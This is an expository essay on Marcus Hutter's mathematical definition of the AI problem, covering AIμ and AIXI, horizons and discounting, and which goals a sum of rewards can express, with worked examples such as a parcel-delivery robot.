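# Defining the AI problem: reinforcement learning when the goal and the environment are unknown

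## The claim that the AI problem is not yet well defined

Engineers design a bridge from a specification of the load it must carry and the ground it will stand on, but nobody has a comparable specification for a machine meant to act intelligently in many different places. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who worked at the Swiss institute IDSIA in the early 2000s, concluded that artificial intelligence (AI) had no exact statement of its central problem, let alone a solution. He proposed a mathematical statement of the problem, which became well known. It uses the setting of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward.

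In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) supposes that computing power is unlimited. Some famously hard problems then become trivial, including perfect chess and the NP-complete problems, a family of search puzzles in which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but may take enormously long to find one. Driving a car and surviving in nature do not become trivial. Hutter's explanation is that even defining these two problems exactly is a challenge, before anyone looks for a method of solving them.

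Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called chess "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal, and described how a machine could in principle play it perfectly. The machine follows every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, which the rules guarantee it will reach. It marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards to the current position. Shannon objected that this would take too long, which would not matter with unlimited computing. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, he estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined one per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

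The same method would not work for driving a car, even on an infinitely fast computer. The machine would have to follow each turn of the wheel to every scene that might come next, but it has no rulebook that lists those scenes or gives their probabilities. It also could not score the outcomes, because nobody has specified how much extra risk of a collision is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

The reasoning behind the example is older than the example. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had already given most of it, and he repeated it with the chess and driving contrast in his book, Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Step by step, it runs like this:

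1. One can describe most facets of intelligence, perhaps all of them, as the maximising of some utility function, a rule that assigns a score to what happens.
2. AI systems should be useful to people.
3. Except in special cases, designers know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance.
4. So the AI problem lacks a definition as well as an algorithm.

The claim about utility functions is open to dispute, because some goals may not reduce to a score. The argument depends on the claim about usefulness, even though that claim looks like a platitude. If any utility function would do, a designer could pick one, such as the number of prime numbers printed per hour, and would then know it exactly. The utility function is hard to know because it has to reflect what other people want.

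Hutter's argument also has a gap, since a problem can be well defined even when the agent does not know everything about it. A card player does not know the next card, but the game is well defined because the composition of the deck fixes the odds. Hutter's conclusion needs the further claim that nobody had defined the best action for an agent that does not know its environment and has no odds to go by. This reading fits his remedy, an agent called AIXI. AIXI also starts out without knowing its environment and weighs all computable environments instead, yet it is still exactly defined.

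### The parts of the problem, in one example

In Hutter's framework, a robot that carries parcels from a depot to people's doors is an *agent*, a system that receives inputs and chooses actions in repeated cycles. In each cycle the robot takes an action, such as sending a command to its wheels, and the *environment* turns that action into the robot's next input. The environment therefore includes the pavement, the weather, the customers, the firm that owns the robot, and the robot's own motors and battery.

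In each cycle, the robot receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a *reward*, a number that the designers build the robot to accumulate. The firm might send a reward of 1 after each delivery and 0 at all other times. The *history* is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. A policy therefore specifies what the robot would do if a dog blocked the gate one morning, even if that never happens. A *utility function* scores whole histories or outcomes, and the sum of the rewards is one such function.

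Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be formally alike, since each reads what the other writes and writes something back. Hutter breaks this symmetry on purpose. He explains that people will be part of the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, not the other way round.

The firm's *intended goal* is to deliver the right parcel to the right door, undamaged, without blocking wheelchair ramps or knocking over cyclists. A reward of 1 per delivery captures only part of this. Hutter's examples show how widely tasks differ in how easily their goals can be specified. In the travelling salesman problem, one of the "special cases" in his argument, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of towns, and a programmer can write down the function to minimise. For the cost of producing a car, one can often build a sufficiently accurate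 model. For a new material with some desired property, the physical models may not exist or may be too hard to use. The most difficult example is presenting paintings that a certain person will like. The designer has only the person's verdict on each painting, and Hutter remarks that programming the function itself would take a scan of the person's brain. The parcel robot falls somewhere in the middle, since anyone can calculate the length of its route but nobody has written out a standard of considerate behaviour.

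The environment is no easier to specify than the goal. Hutter considers an agent with input like that from a video camera, and for illustration he gives it a lifetime of about 2³² cycles and about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent will almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so its designers cannot specify the environment by listing situations. They also cannot leave the agent to learn everything from experience. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, before it has had time to learn about recharging. He concludes that a robot with a body needs some built-in abilities. In practice, then, the environment is only partly unknown, and designers have to build in what they know about it.

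### What it takes to define a problem

Hutter uses "formal solution" to mean a rigorous mathematical definition that uniquely specifies the solution, whether or not a machine can compute it. No machine can compute AIXI. According to *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a single formula determines every action the agent takes once one has chosen finite sets of actions and percepts, a reference computer and a finite lifetime.

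Hutter claims that his theory turns the AI problem into a purely computational one, though most engineers would find it strange to call the theory a solution. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) still described it as complete in the sense of "well-defining the general AI problem". According to the publisher's abstract, a later textbook from Google DeepMind, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), offers a framework for formulating virtually all AI problems.

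Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) presents a single algorithm that solves any well-defined problem. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method with provable correctness and speed. But the user must first specify the problem formally, which is possible for chess, while driving still lacks such a specification.

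AI researchers already had a different notion of a well-defined problem. John McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such test, so McCarthy could restate every well-defined problem as finding an input on which a given machine produces a desired output.

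Any problem of this kind that has a solution can be solved crudely by trying all inputs in order. The solver runs each input for a limited number of steps and returns to it later with a higher limit, so it never gets stuck on a computation that does not end. McCarthy compared this to looking for a mathematical proof by going through every possible English essay. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the 1956 workshop that many regard as the birth of the field, contains the same definition and the same complaint about trying every answer.

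Chess passes McCarthy's test, because a long enough search can confirm that a move preserves a win. Driving does not seem to pass, because the proposed solution is a policy. A passenger can judge a finished trip, but no finite number of trips can confirm that a policy is the best one, or even that it is safe. McCarthy noted that not every worthwhile problem is well defined in his sense. His example, which fits driving fairly well, was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers and no way of deciding in a reasonable time whether one of them could be improved.

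McCarthy's standard and Hutter's differ, but neither is simply stricter than the other. McCarthy's test may accept many different answers, whereas Hutter requires a single answer and adds a rule for breaking ties. Yet AIXI fails McCarthy's test despite having an exact definition, because no test can always confirm in finitely many steps which action AIXI takes after a given history. If such a test existed, a computer could run it on all the possible actions in parallel, since there are finitely many, and wait for one to pass. This would compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

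### Is driving undefined, or only hard to describe?

Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, doubted that there is a real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features that people had required of a "well structured" problem. It must have a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it, which is close to McCarthy's condition. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the states in between, the possible moves and any knowledge it may acquire on the way. If the solver acts on the outside world, its representation must reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a feasible amount of computation.

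Even chess does not meet all the criteria on that list. A player with limited capacity cannot find the best move and has to rely on an approximate evaluation of the board. The opponent's replies then surprise the player, who has to keep redefining the problem during the game. Simon thought that most problems seem definite only because people confuse the idealised problem, posed to a solver with unlimited capacity, with the one an actual solver faces. In his account, problems start out ill structured, and people give them structure while preparing them for a solver.

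Hutter's thought experiment in effect removes the last of Simon's six conditions, the one about computation. Chess then meets the other five. A robot in a real environment still does not, because its internal model omits most of the physical detail and predicts the effects of its actions only roughly. An architect designing a house is further from meeting them, because the architect starts with no definite criterion of success. Simon's list therefore supports the contrast between chess and driving, at least for a solver with unlimited computation.

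Simon drew a much more relaxed conclusion from it, however. The robot can keep revising its representation as new information arrives, so at each moment it has a well-structured problem to solve, though the problem keeps changing. AI would need no new kind of mechanism for this. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, and in that respect his optimism looks justified, since it was evidently possible to build a useful driver without an exact definition of driving. But Simon's account gives no standard for telling a good revision from a bad one, and Hutter wanted a definition to provide one.

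Chess is also well defined partly because we conventionally assume a perfect opponent. The backward search that Shannon described finds the best result a player can force against perfect replies. Hutter points out that this is the best way to play only if the opponent is rational too. A player who notices a pattern in an opponent's mistakes can do better by choosing different moves from those the search recommends. "Win as many games as possible against the members of this club" is therefore a problem with an unknown environment, and unlimited computing does not solve it until someone describes how the members play.

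A programmer could also define driving by convention, by writing a traffic simulator and a scoring rule. Unlimited computing would then be enough to find the best policy for the simulator, as in chess. But the simulator can be wrong about real roads, whereas the rules of chess cannot be wrong about chess. The objection that driving is only hard to describe, as far as the environment goes, therefore has some merit. Traffic behaves in some definite way whether or not anyone has written it down, and some policy would do best in it for a fixed goal.

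Hutter could reasonably reply that the best policy for traffic as it actually is might brake for a child who has not yet come into view, on a street where nothing gave a warning. A designer can't ask for that, only for the best policy given what the car has seen so far. That policy depends on how much weight the car should give to each possibility it has not ruled out. A complete description of traffic would make these weights unnecessary, but nobody has one, so somebody has to choose the weights, and it seems right to call the problem undefined.

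The claim fits the goal even better. In Hutter's painting example, the designer can consult at least one person about their taste. A car serves its passengers but also affects pedestrians, other drivers and people who live beside the road, and these groups disagree about speed, noise and acceptable risk. They are more like Simon's architect and client, who work out what they want as the design proceeds. The designer could not work out from more facts about traffic how many seconds of a pedestrian's time to trade for a minute of the passenger's.

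## Writing down the problem when goal and environment are known

Hutter first solves an easier problem, in which the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves and what the agent should collect. He calls the resulting agent AIμ, where the Greek letter μ (mu) stands for the environment. Hutter says AIμ is unremarkable because it restates sequential decision theory, the standard mathematics for a series of choices in which earlier ones affect later ones. Even with all this knowledge, the designer has choices to make, and a careless choice can produce an agent that works forever without collecting anything.

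### Actions, percepts and probabilities

The designer starts by listing the actions the agent can take and the percepts it can receive. Hutter requires both lists to be finite, each reward to lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and the agent's lifetime to be a finite number of cycles, m. Together these conditions guarantee that a best policy exists. With infinitely many actions, there might be none. For example, if an agent names a whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always have earned more.

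In cycle k, the agent takes action aₖ and then receives percept eₖ, which includes the reward rₖ. The percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on future actions. The agent and the environment each have a memory that the other cannot read, so the environment can hold facts that the agent never observes directly, such as the cards in an opponent's hand.

The designer then describes the environment by a probability distribution, μ. For every possible history and next action, μ gives the probability of each percept. For the parcel robot, one of these is the probability that ringing a particular bell, after a particular morning's journey, leads to an open door and a reward of 1. The mathematics is the same whether the environment is truly random, like a dice game, or follows fixed rules that the designer is unsure of. For AIμ, Hutter assumes that μ is correct.

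In AIμ, the agent should maximise the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, in which every cycle counts equally. Since the agent cannot foresee its percepts, it maximises the expected total, which is the average total over all possible sequences of percepts, weighted by their probabilities. A policy's value is the expected total reward it earns.

### The formula for AIμ

The easiest way to find the best policy is to start at the end. In the last cycle, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. This gives a number for every history that could lead up to the last cycle, namely the most the agent can expect from there. One cycle earlier, the agent takes each possible percept and adds its reward to the number for the history it leads to. It averages these sums over the percepts and picks the action with the highest average. Working back to the present in this way gives the AIμ policy.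 Written in one line, with h for the history so far, the action in cycle k is:

```
aₖ = argmax  Σ   max   Σ    …  max  Σ   (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)
       aₖ    eₖ  aₖ₊₁  eₖ₊₁    aₘ   eₘ
```

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes the rule with a for actions and e for percepts, as here, while Hutter's original uses other letters. "Argmax" picks the action that gives the highest result, and Σ (sigma) means summing over all possible percepts. The rule weights each total by its probability under μ, so the sums are averages. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest average total reward, assuming that after every later percept it will again choose the best action available, until its lifetime ends.

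No policy can have a higher expected total under μ, because the formula takes the maximum at every step. Shannon's backward search through chess is the special case in which the opponent always makes the strongest reply, so there is only one percept to average over. If μ describes a weaker player, an agent using the same formula exploits that player's mistakes.

In the formula, the agent's current situation is its whole history, so no situation ever occurs twice. Much of reinforcement learning assumes instead that the environment is Markovian, meaning that the latest percept contains everything that matters for what happens next. This assumption fails for a robot that has just turned a corner and can no longer see the cyclist behind it. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, uses the same general setting and points out that its agent has a single life, with no repeatable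 trials. This generality requires a lot of computation. A brute-force search for an agent with two actions, two possible percepts and 110 cycles left would have to go through 4¹¹⁰ branches, or about 10⁶⁶.

### Why the agent should sometimes make a worse guess

Hutter gives a small example in which looking only one step ahead fails. In each cycle the agent chooses an input, 0 or 1, and a function returns 1, 2, 3 or 4, where lower is better. There are 16 such functions, since each of the two inputs can have any of four values, and μ gives them all equal probability. Suppose the agent tries 0 and the function returns 2.

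A greedy agent considers only the next result. Input 0 will certainly return 2 again, while input 1 will return 2.5 on average, because 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely. The agent chooses 0 and learns nothing new, so it faces the same choice in the next cycle. It repeats 0 forever, even though there is a one in four chance that input 1 would have returned 1 every time.

AIμ counts all the remaining results. With n cycles left, staying with input 0 gives a total of 2n. Trying input 1 gives 2.5 on average in the first cycle, and the agent can then use whichever input returned the lower value. With probability 1/4 this is input 1, which returns 1. Otherwise the agent can do no better than 2. Each later cycle therefore averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, and the expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1). The two plans have the same expected total, 6, when three cycles are left. With four left, trying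 input 1 gives 7.75 against 8 for staying with input 0, and the advantage grows by 0.25 with each additional cycle.

In his 2000 paper, Hutter derives a general condition that gives the same threshold. A bad result affects only one cycle, since the agent can go back to the old input. Here the expected loss is 0.75, because the values 3 and 4 are worse than 2 by 1 and by 2, and each has a probability of 1/4. A good result helps in every remaining cycle, with an expected gain of 0.25 per cycle. The trial is therefore worth making when 0.25n is more than 0.75.

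The advantage comes entirely from the agent's ability to react. If it had to fix all four inputs in advance, each use of input 1 would lose 2.5 on average, and the best plan would be 0 four times, for a total of 8. This is why the AIμ formula alternates between choosing and averaging instead of choosing a complete list of actions first. Greed does no harm in pure prediction, because the forecast doesn't affect what the agent learns. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, and so gains nothing from a deliberately worse one. Outside such cases, actions that are suboptimal over a short horizon can bring more reward over a long one, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says in a discussion that takes AIXI as its ideal.

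### Three ways to ask for a low value

In this calculation, the goal was a low sum of results, which is the same as a low average. The designer might instead care only about the final result, or only about the best result found. Hutter treats these as separate problems, and the best behaviour differs between them even in the tiny example. The table gives the best next input after the first try returns 2, with the expected cost of the better plan and then of the alternative.

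| What the designer wants | 1 cycle left | 2 cycles left | 4 cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good average | Repeat 0 (2 against 2.5) | Repeat 0 (4 against 4.25) | Try 1 (7.75 against 8) |
| A good last guess | Repeat 0 (2 against 2.5) | Try 1 (1.75 against 2) | Try 1 (1.75 against 2) |
| One good guess at any time | Try 1 (1.75 against 2) | Try 1 (1.75 against 2) | Try 1 (1.75 against 2) |

If only the last guess matters, the agent can try something new without penalty as long as it has time to go back to an earlier guess. If one good guess is enough, it can do so even in the final cycle. Hutter thought that most applications need a good last guess, but that a good average might suit his painting example better, presumably because the person has to look at every picture. He expected the last-guess and one-good-guess agents to behave very similarly, and in this example they only need to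 differ in the final cycle.

Hutter does not regard this variety as a fault of the theory, because "minimise this function in so many tries" is itself ambiguous. That seems right, but it means that a designer can write down the function exactly without fully specifying the goal. The same thing happens in chess. Suppose the agent receives a reward for each win and plays for a fixed number of moves, with a new game starting whenever one ends. Hutter points out that the stronger player will then keep games short to fit in more wins, and may even prefer a quick draw to a long victory, while the weaker player will drag games out to lose fewer. Fixing the number of games instead removes both incentives.

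### The agent that never takes a day off

Hutter gives an example against removing the lifetime m by letting the agent run forever. An agent that has worked for √l consecutive days can take l consecutive days of holiday, so 3 days of work earn 9 days off and 10 days earn 100. It receives a reward of 1 for each day off and 0 for each day of work.

If the agent will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Shorter blocks earn less. For example, repeating two days of work followed by four days off would earn a little over 70.

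The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before it stops. The best number of working days is the s for which s + s² equals the lifetime, so it is roughly the square root of the lifetime. On day 1,000, for example, the agent should still be working if it will live for 1,001,000 days or more. Given a long enough lifetime, the agent should work on any particular day. So if the designer lets the lifetime grow without limit, the agent works every day and collects nothing, which is the worst possible result. Hutter discusses this under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in this example never stops working.

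An agent with an endless life can still do well. It could work for 10 days and rest for 100, then work for 11 and rest for 121, and so on, and the share of days off would approach 100%. The agent goes wrong because it plans for the largest total reward at the end of its life, and the end keeps moving away. Better information would not help, since AIμ already knows the environment perfectly. Similarly, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some utility functions have no optimal policy because acting one step later is always better. Maximising the average reward over an infinite life does not solve the problem either, because no finite period at the start affects that average. The agent could waste its first million years without lowering its score.

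A fixed lifetime avoids this, but the designer has to choose the right length. If the owner switches off the 110-day agent on day 10, it will have earned nothing. Hutter adds that the lifetime is usually unknown in advance, since people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. An agent that puts off all useful output to produce more later is likely to be switched off early. In Schmidhuber's version of the problem, the lifetime can be unknown and can depend on what the agent does, so the expected total also accounts for ways the agent could prolong its own life.

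### Discounting later rewards

Designers usually handle an unknown lifetime by discounting, or giving later rewards less weight. Geometric discounting, the most common kind, multiplies a reward by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every cycle of delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) justifies these weights for an agent that has a constant chance of 1 − γ of dying in each cycle and does not care what happens afterwards. The weights also fit a fixed rate of interest. But the main attraction of geometric discounting may be convenience. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) concludes that the model does not follow from rationality or from observed human behaviour, and that economists adopted it because it was tractable.

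Choosing γ again limits how far ahead the agent looks. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures this limit by the effective horizon, the distance beyond which half of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.95 it is about 14 cycles, whatever the agent's age. In the holiday example, the best plan under this discount is to work for 5 days, take 25 off and start again. The agent will never work for 100 days to earn 10,000 days off. Hutter's general point is that every horizon is too short for some task, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

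One could also give full weight to rewards in the next few cycles and none to later ones, as chess programs do when they search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which this fails. An agent can take a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 in the next cycle, 3/4 in the one after, and so on. An agent that considers only the current cycle and the next plans to wait and take 2/3. In the next cycle, it plans to wait again for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9 takes 3/4 in the third cycle, because the next increase is too small to make up for the delay. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards that grow this way.

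The agent that waits forever is time-inconsistent, meaning it makes plans and later abandons them even though it has learned nothing new. Many people similarly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have the $100 at once than wait a day for the $110. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, can produce this reversal. If a delay of d days multiplies the value of money by 1/(1 + 0.2d), the $110 is worth more than the $100 when viewed 30 days ahead (15.3 against 14.3) but less once the 30 days have passed (91.7 against 100).

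Lattimore and Hutter proved which discounts avoid such reversals. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses later in life are the original weights multiplied by some constant. If the weight depends only on the delay, as in the dollar example, only geometric discounting is consistent. But a weight can also depend on the date of the reward, counted from the start of the agent's life, and the designer can choose any fixed list of such weights without making the agent inconsistent. A fixed lifetime is one such list, with a weight of 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same notation for fixed lifetimes and other discounts.

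A designer can give a reward in cycle t a weight of 1/t². The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people seem to behave this way too, since someone aged k rarely plans for more than about the next k years. In his 2003 paper, however, he was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with limiting the agent's foresight from the start. He favoured what he called the universal discount, which gives cycle t a weight of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. AIXI uses a similar preference for simplicity to weigh environments. The sum of these weights is finite, yet the effective horizon grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A designer can still make the agent less patient by shrinking the later rewards.

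| Rule | Weight of a reward in cycle t | How far ahead the agent looks | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | Up to cycle m | The date of the end is known |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next h cycles, then 0 | Always h cycles | Nothing later matters, and abandoned plans do little harm |
| Geometric | γᵗ | A constant distance | The chance of ending is the same in every cycle |
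| Quadratic | 1/t² | About as far as the agent has already lived | Foresight should grow with age |
| Universal | 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵗ⁾ | Eventually further than any computable function | Dates that are simple to describe deserve more weight |

The universal discount rests on a strange assumption. Cycle 1,000,000 counts for more than most of the cycles just before it because a short program can print the number. No machine can compute the weights exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference computer. These problems matter little for a theoretical ideal that is itself incomputable. But someone who intends to build an agent can at least check the alternative assumption that it has a constant chance of being switched off.

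The problem can also be written without a discount. Lattimore and Hutter describe a proposal to build any preference for early rewards into the environment, by making later rewards smaller. This is more flexible, but it works only in environments where the expected future reward shrinks to zero, and it removes a simple way to control how short-sighted the agent is.

There are few experiments in this area. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a version of AIμ that plans by sampling possible futures, and ran it in a simple environment with geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting (the family to which 1/t² belongs). The agent behaved as the theory predicts, provided they chose suitable planner settings. This confirms the mathematics in a case where the answer was already known, but doesn't show which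 discount suits a complicated task.

How much the choice of horizon matters depends on the environment. If the agent plays separate games of limited length, and no game affects the next, any fixed lifetime or moving horizon that always reaches the end of the current game leads to the same moves. The holiday example is at the other extreme, because when the agent takes its first day off may depend on how long it will live. In 2003 Hutter did not know whether the horizon would prove a minor or a central issue for planning in AI generally. He suggested that any sufficiently large and simple lifetime might do, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles. With that lifetime, the agent in his holiday example would work for about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ days before taking its first day off.

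## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

AIμ maximises a sum of rewards, so it is only useful for goals that a designer can express this way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that this is no real restriction. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step.

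This is only a claim that suitable rewards exist. Even when a goal has a suitable reward, people may be unable to find it.

### From preferences to a utility function

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories. The owner of the parcel robot, for example, might compare a day with ten deliveries to a coin toss between a day with twenty and a day with none. The environment only limits which gambles the robot can bring about, and is not part of the goal.

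In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, found four conditions on such preferences, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the owner prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an owner who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if the owner prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome C does not change the preference.
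- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the owner's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the owner finds exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each history, such that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Continuity provides a way to measure utility. If the best possible day has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an ordinary day has a utility of 0.7 when the owner is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best day and a 30% chance of the worst. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a utility or reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such numbers to words whose meaning lies in the preferences they stand for.

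A designer can easily turn a utility function into rewards if each reward may depend on the whole history. In each cycle, the environment gives a reward equal to the change in utility from the latest step. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. Hutter's framework allows them as long as none is negative. With a fixed lifetime, the designer can ensure this by adding the same constant to every reward, which does not change the best policy. So in Hutter's setting, the four axioms are enough for a sum of rewards to express the goal.

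### What a reward without memory requires

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the latest step, such as the current state and action. This makes good policies much easier to compute. Bowling and colleagues identified the extra condition a goal must meet for a Markovian reward to express it, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

Suppose the owner compares two ways the rest of the day could go, A and B, and the same step t then comes before both. The condition is that this multiplies the difference in utility by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B:

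```
u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))
```

Let B be the empty history, in which nothing more happens, with a utility of 0. Write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation then becomes:

```
u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)
```

This is a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five conditions. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The discount γ(t) can differ from one step to the next. If it is always 1, the agent maximises the undiscounted total, and if it is always 0.95, the discounting is geometric.

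Because γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink or erase the difference in value between two continuations but cannot reverse their order. A Markovian reward therefore cannot express a goal in which the agent's past actions change what it should do now.

### Passing on the same side

A year earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found simple goals of this sort. They considered three ways a designer might define a task:

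- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than every other policy;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a task like "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty".

For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markovian reward. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the task of taking the same action in both.

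Suppose the parcel robot alternates between a pavement and a bridge, and passes one pedestrian in each place, on the left or on the right. The firm doesn't mind which side the robot uses as long as it is consistent. Of the four policies, LL and RR are acceptable, while LR (left on the pavement, right on the bridge) and RL are not.

With a Markovian reward, what the robot earns on the pavement does not depend on what it does on the bridge. Write P for its discounted total on the pavement and B for its total on the bridge, so that V(LR), the value of LR, is P(left) + B(right). Then:

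```
V(LL) + V(RR) = P(left) + P(right) + B(left) + B(right) = V(LR) + V(RL)
```

If both consistent policies were better than both inconsistent ones, the first sum would be larger than the last, which is impossible. A reward of 1 for every pass on the left makes LL the best policy but RR the worst. Equal rewards for both sides make all four policies equally good.

The firm could give up its flexibility and tell the robot to keep left. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. They still think a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, so the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training does find.

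Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike, though Abel and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold in other environments.

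### What changes when the reward has a memory

The passing problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous pass. The firm gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot passes on the same side as last time, so LL and RR earn the most and the other two policies earn nothing. A designer can get the same result by including the last pass in the state.

Reward machines, small automata that track the stage a task has reached, apply this idea more generally. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies in a two-state environment that reward machines can express but Markovian rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can also express this ranking, but it cannot express another one that Markovian rewards can.

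A reward that depends on history can also express some attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate report that a Markovian reward cannot make an agent risk-averse about the total of another reward, for example by making it value the square root of that total. A history-dependent reward can do this by giving the agent, in each cycle, the increase in the square root of the total so far.

Letting the reward depend on history does not help when two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable policy keeps the agent in one state forever, but the task also specifies what the agent should do in the other state. Policies that differ only in that other state produce the same histories, so they earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such demands from their definition of a goal. That seems a little too strict, since a firm could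 reasonably care what its robot would do if a child ran in front of it, even if no child ever does. But the firm presumably thinks this could happen, and if it has some probability of happening, the reward can depend on how the robot responds.

Skalse and Abate give a harder example, the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. This concerns what the agent could have done, which may not be clear from a record of what it did. Someone could list the places with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them, but only if they knew the environment.

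### Goals that break the axioms

A goal that violates one of the four original axioms has no suitable reward, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. One example is a goal with a constraint on an average, such as the firm wanting as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of complaints is at most one a day.

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
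| Drive carefully | 10 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 20 | 2 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The firm prefers careful driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot stays in the depot. Fast driving on the remaining days then gives 10 deliveries and 1 complaint on average, which is within the limit, while careful driving gives 5 deliveries. The firm now prefers fast driving, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure.

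Subtracting a penalty for each complaint doesn't solve this. The firm's best plan is to toss a coin to choose between careful and fast driving, which averages 15 deliveries and 1 complaint. With a penalty of 5, this plan is worth 10, the same as careful driving or fast driving alone. With any other penalty, one of those two is worth more than the coin toss.

One reply is that the firm has chosen an odd quantity to limit. A reward can penalise every day with more than one complaint. If the robot works for years, a reward can also depend on the actual average number of complaints per day over those years, because the history determines that average. But no reward can enforce a limit on an average over days that might have happened but did not.

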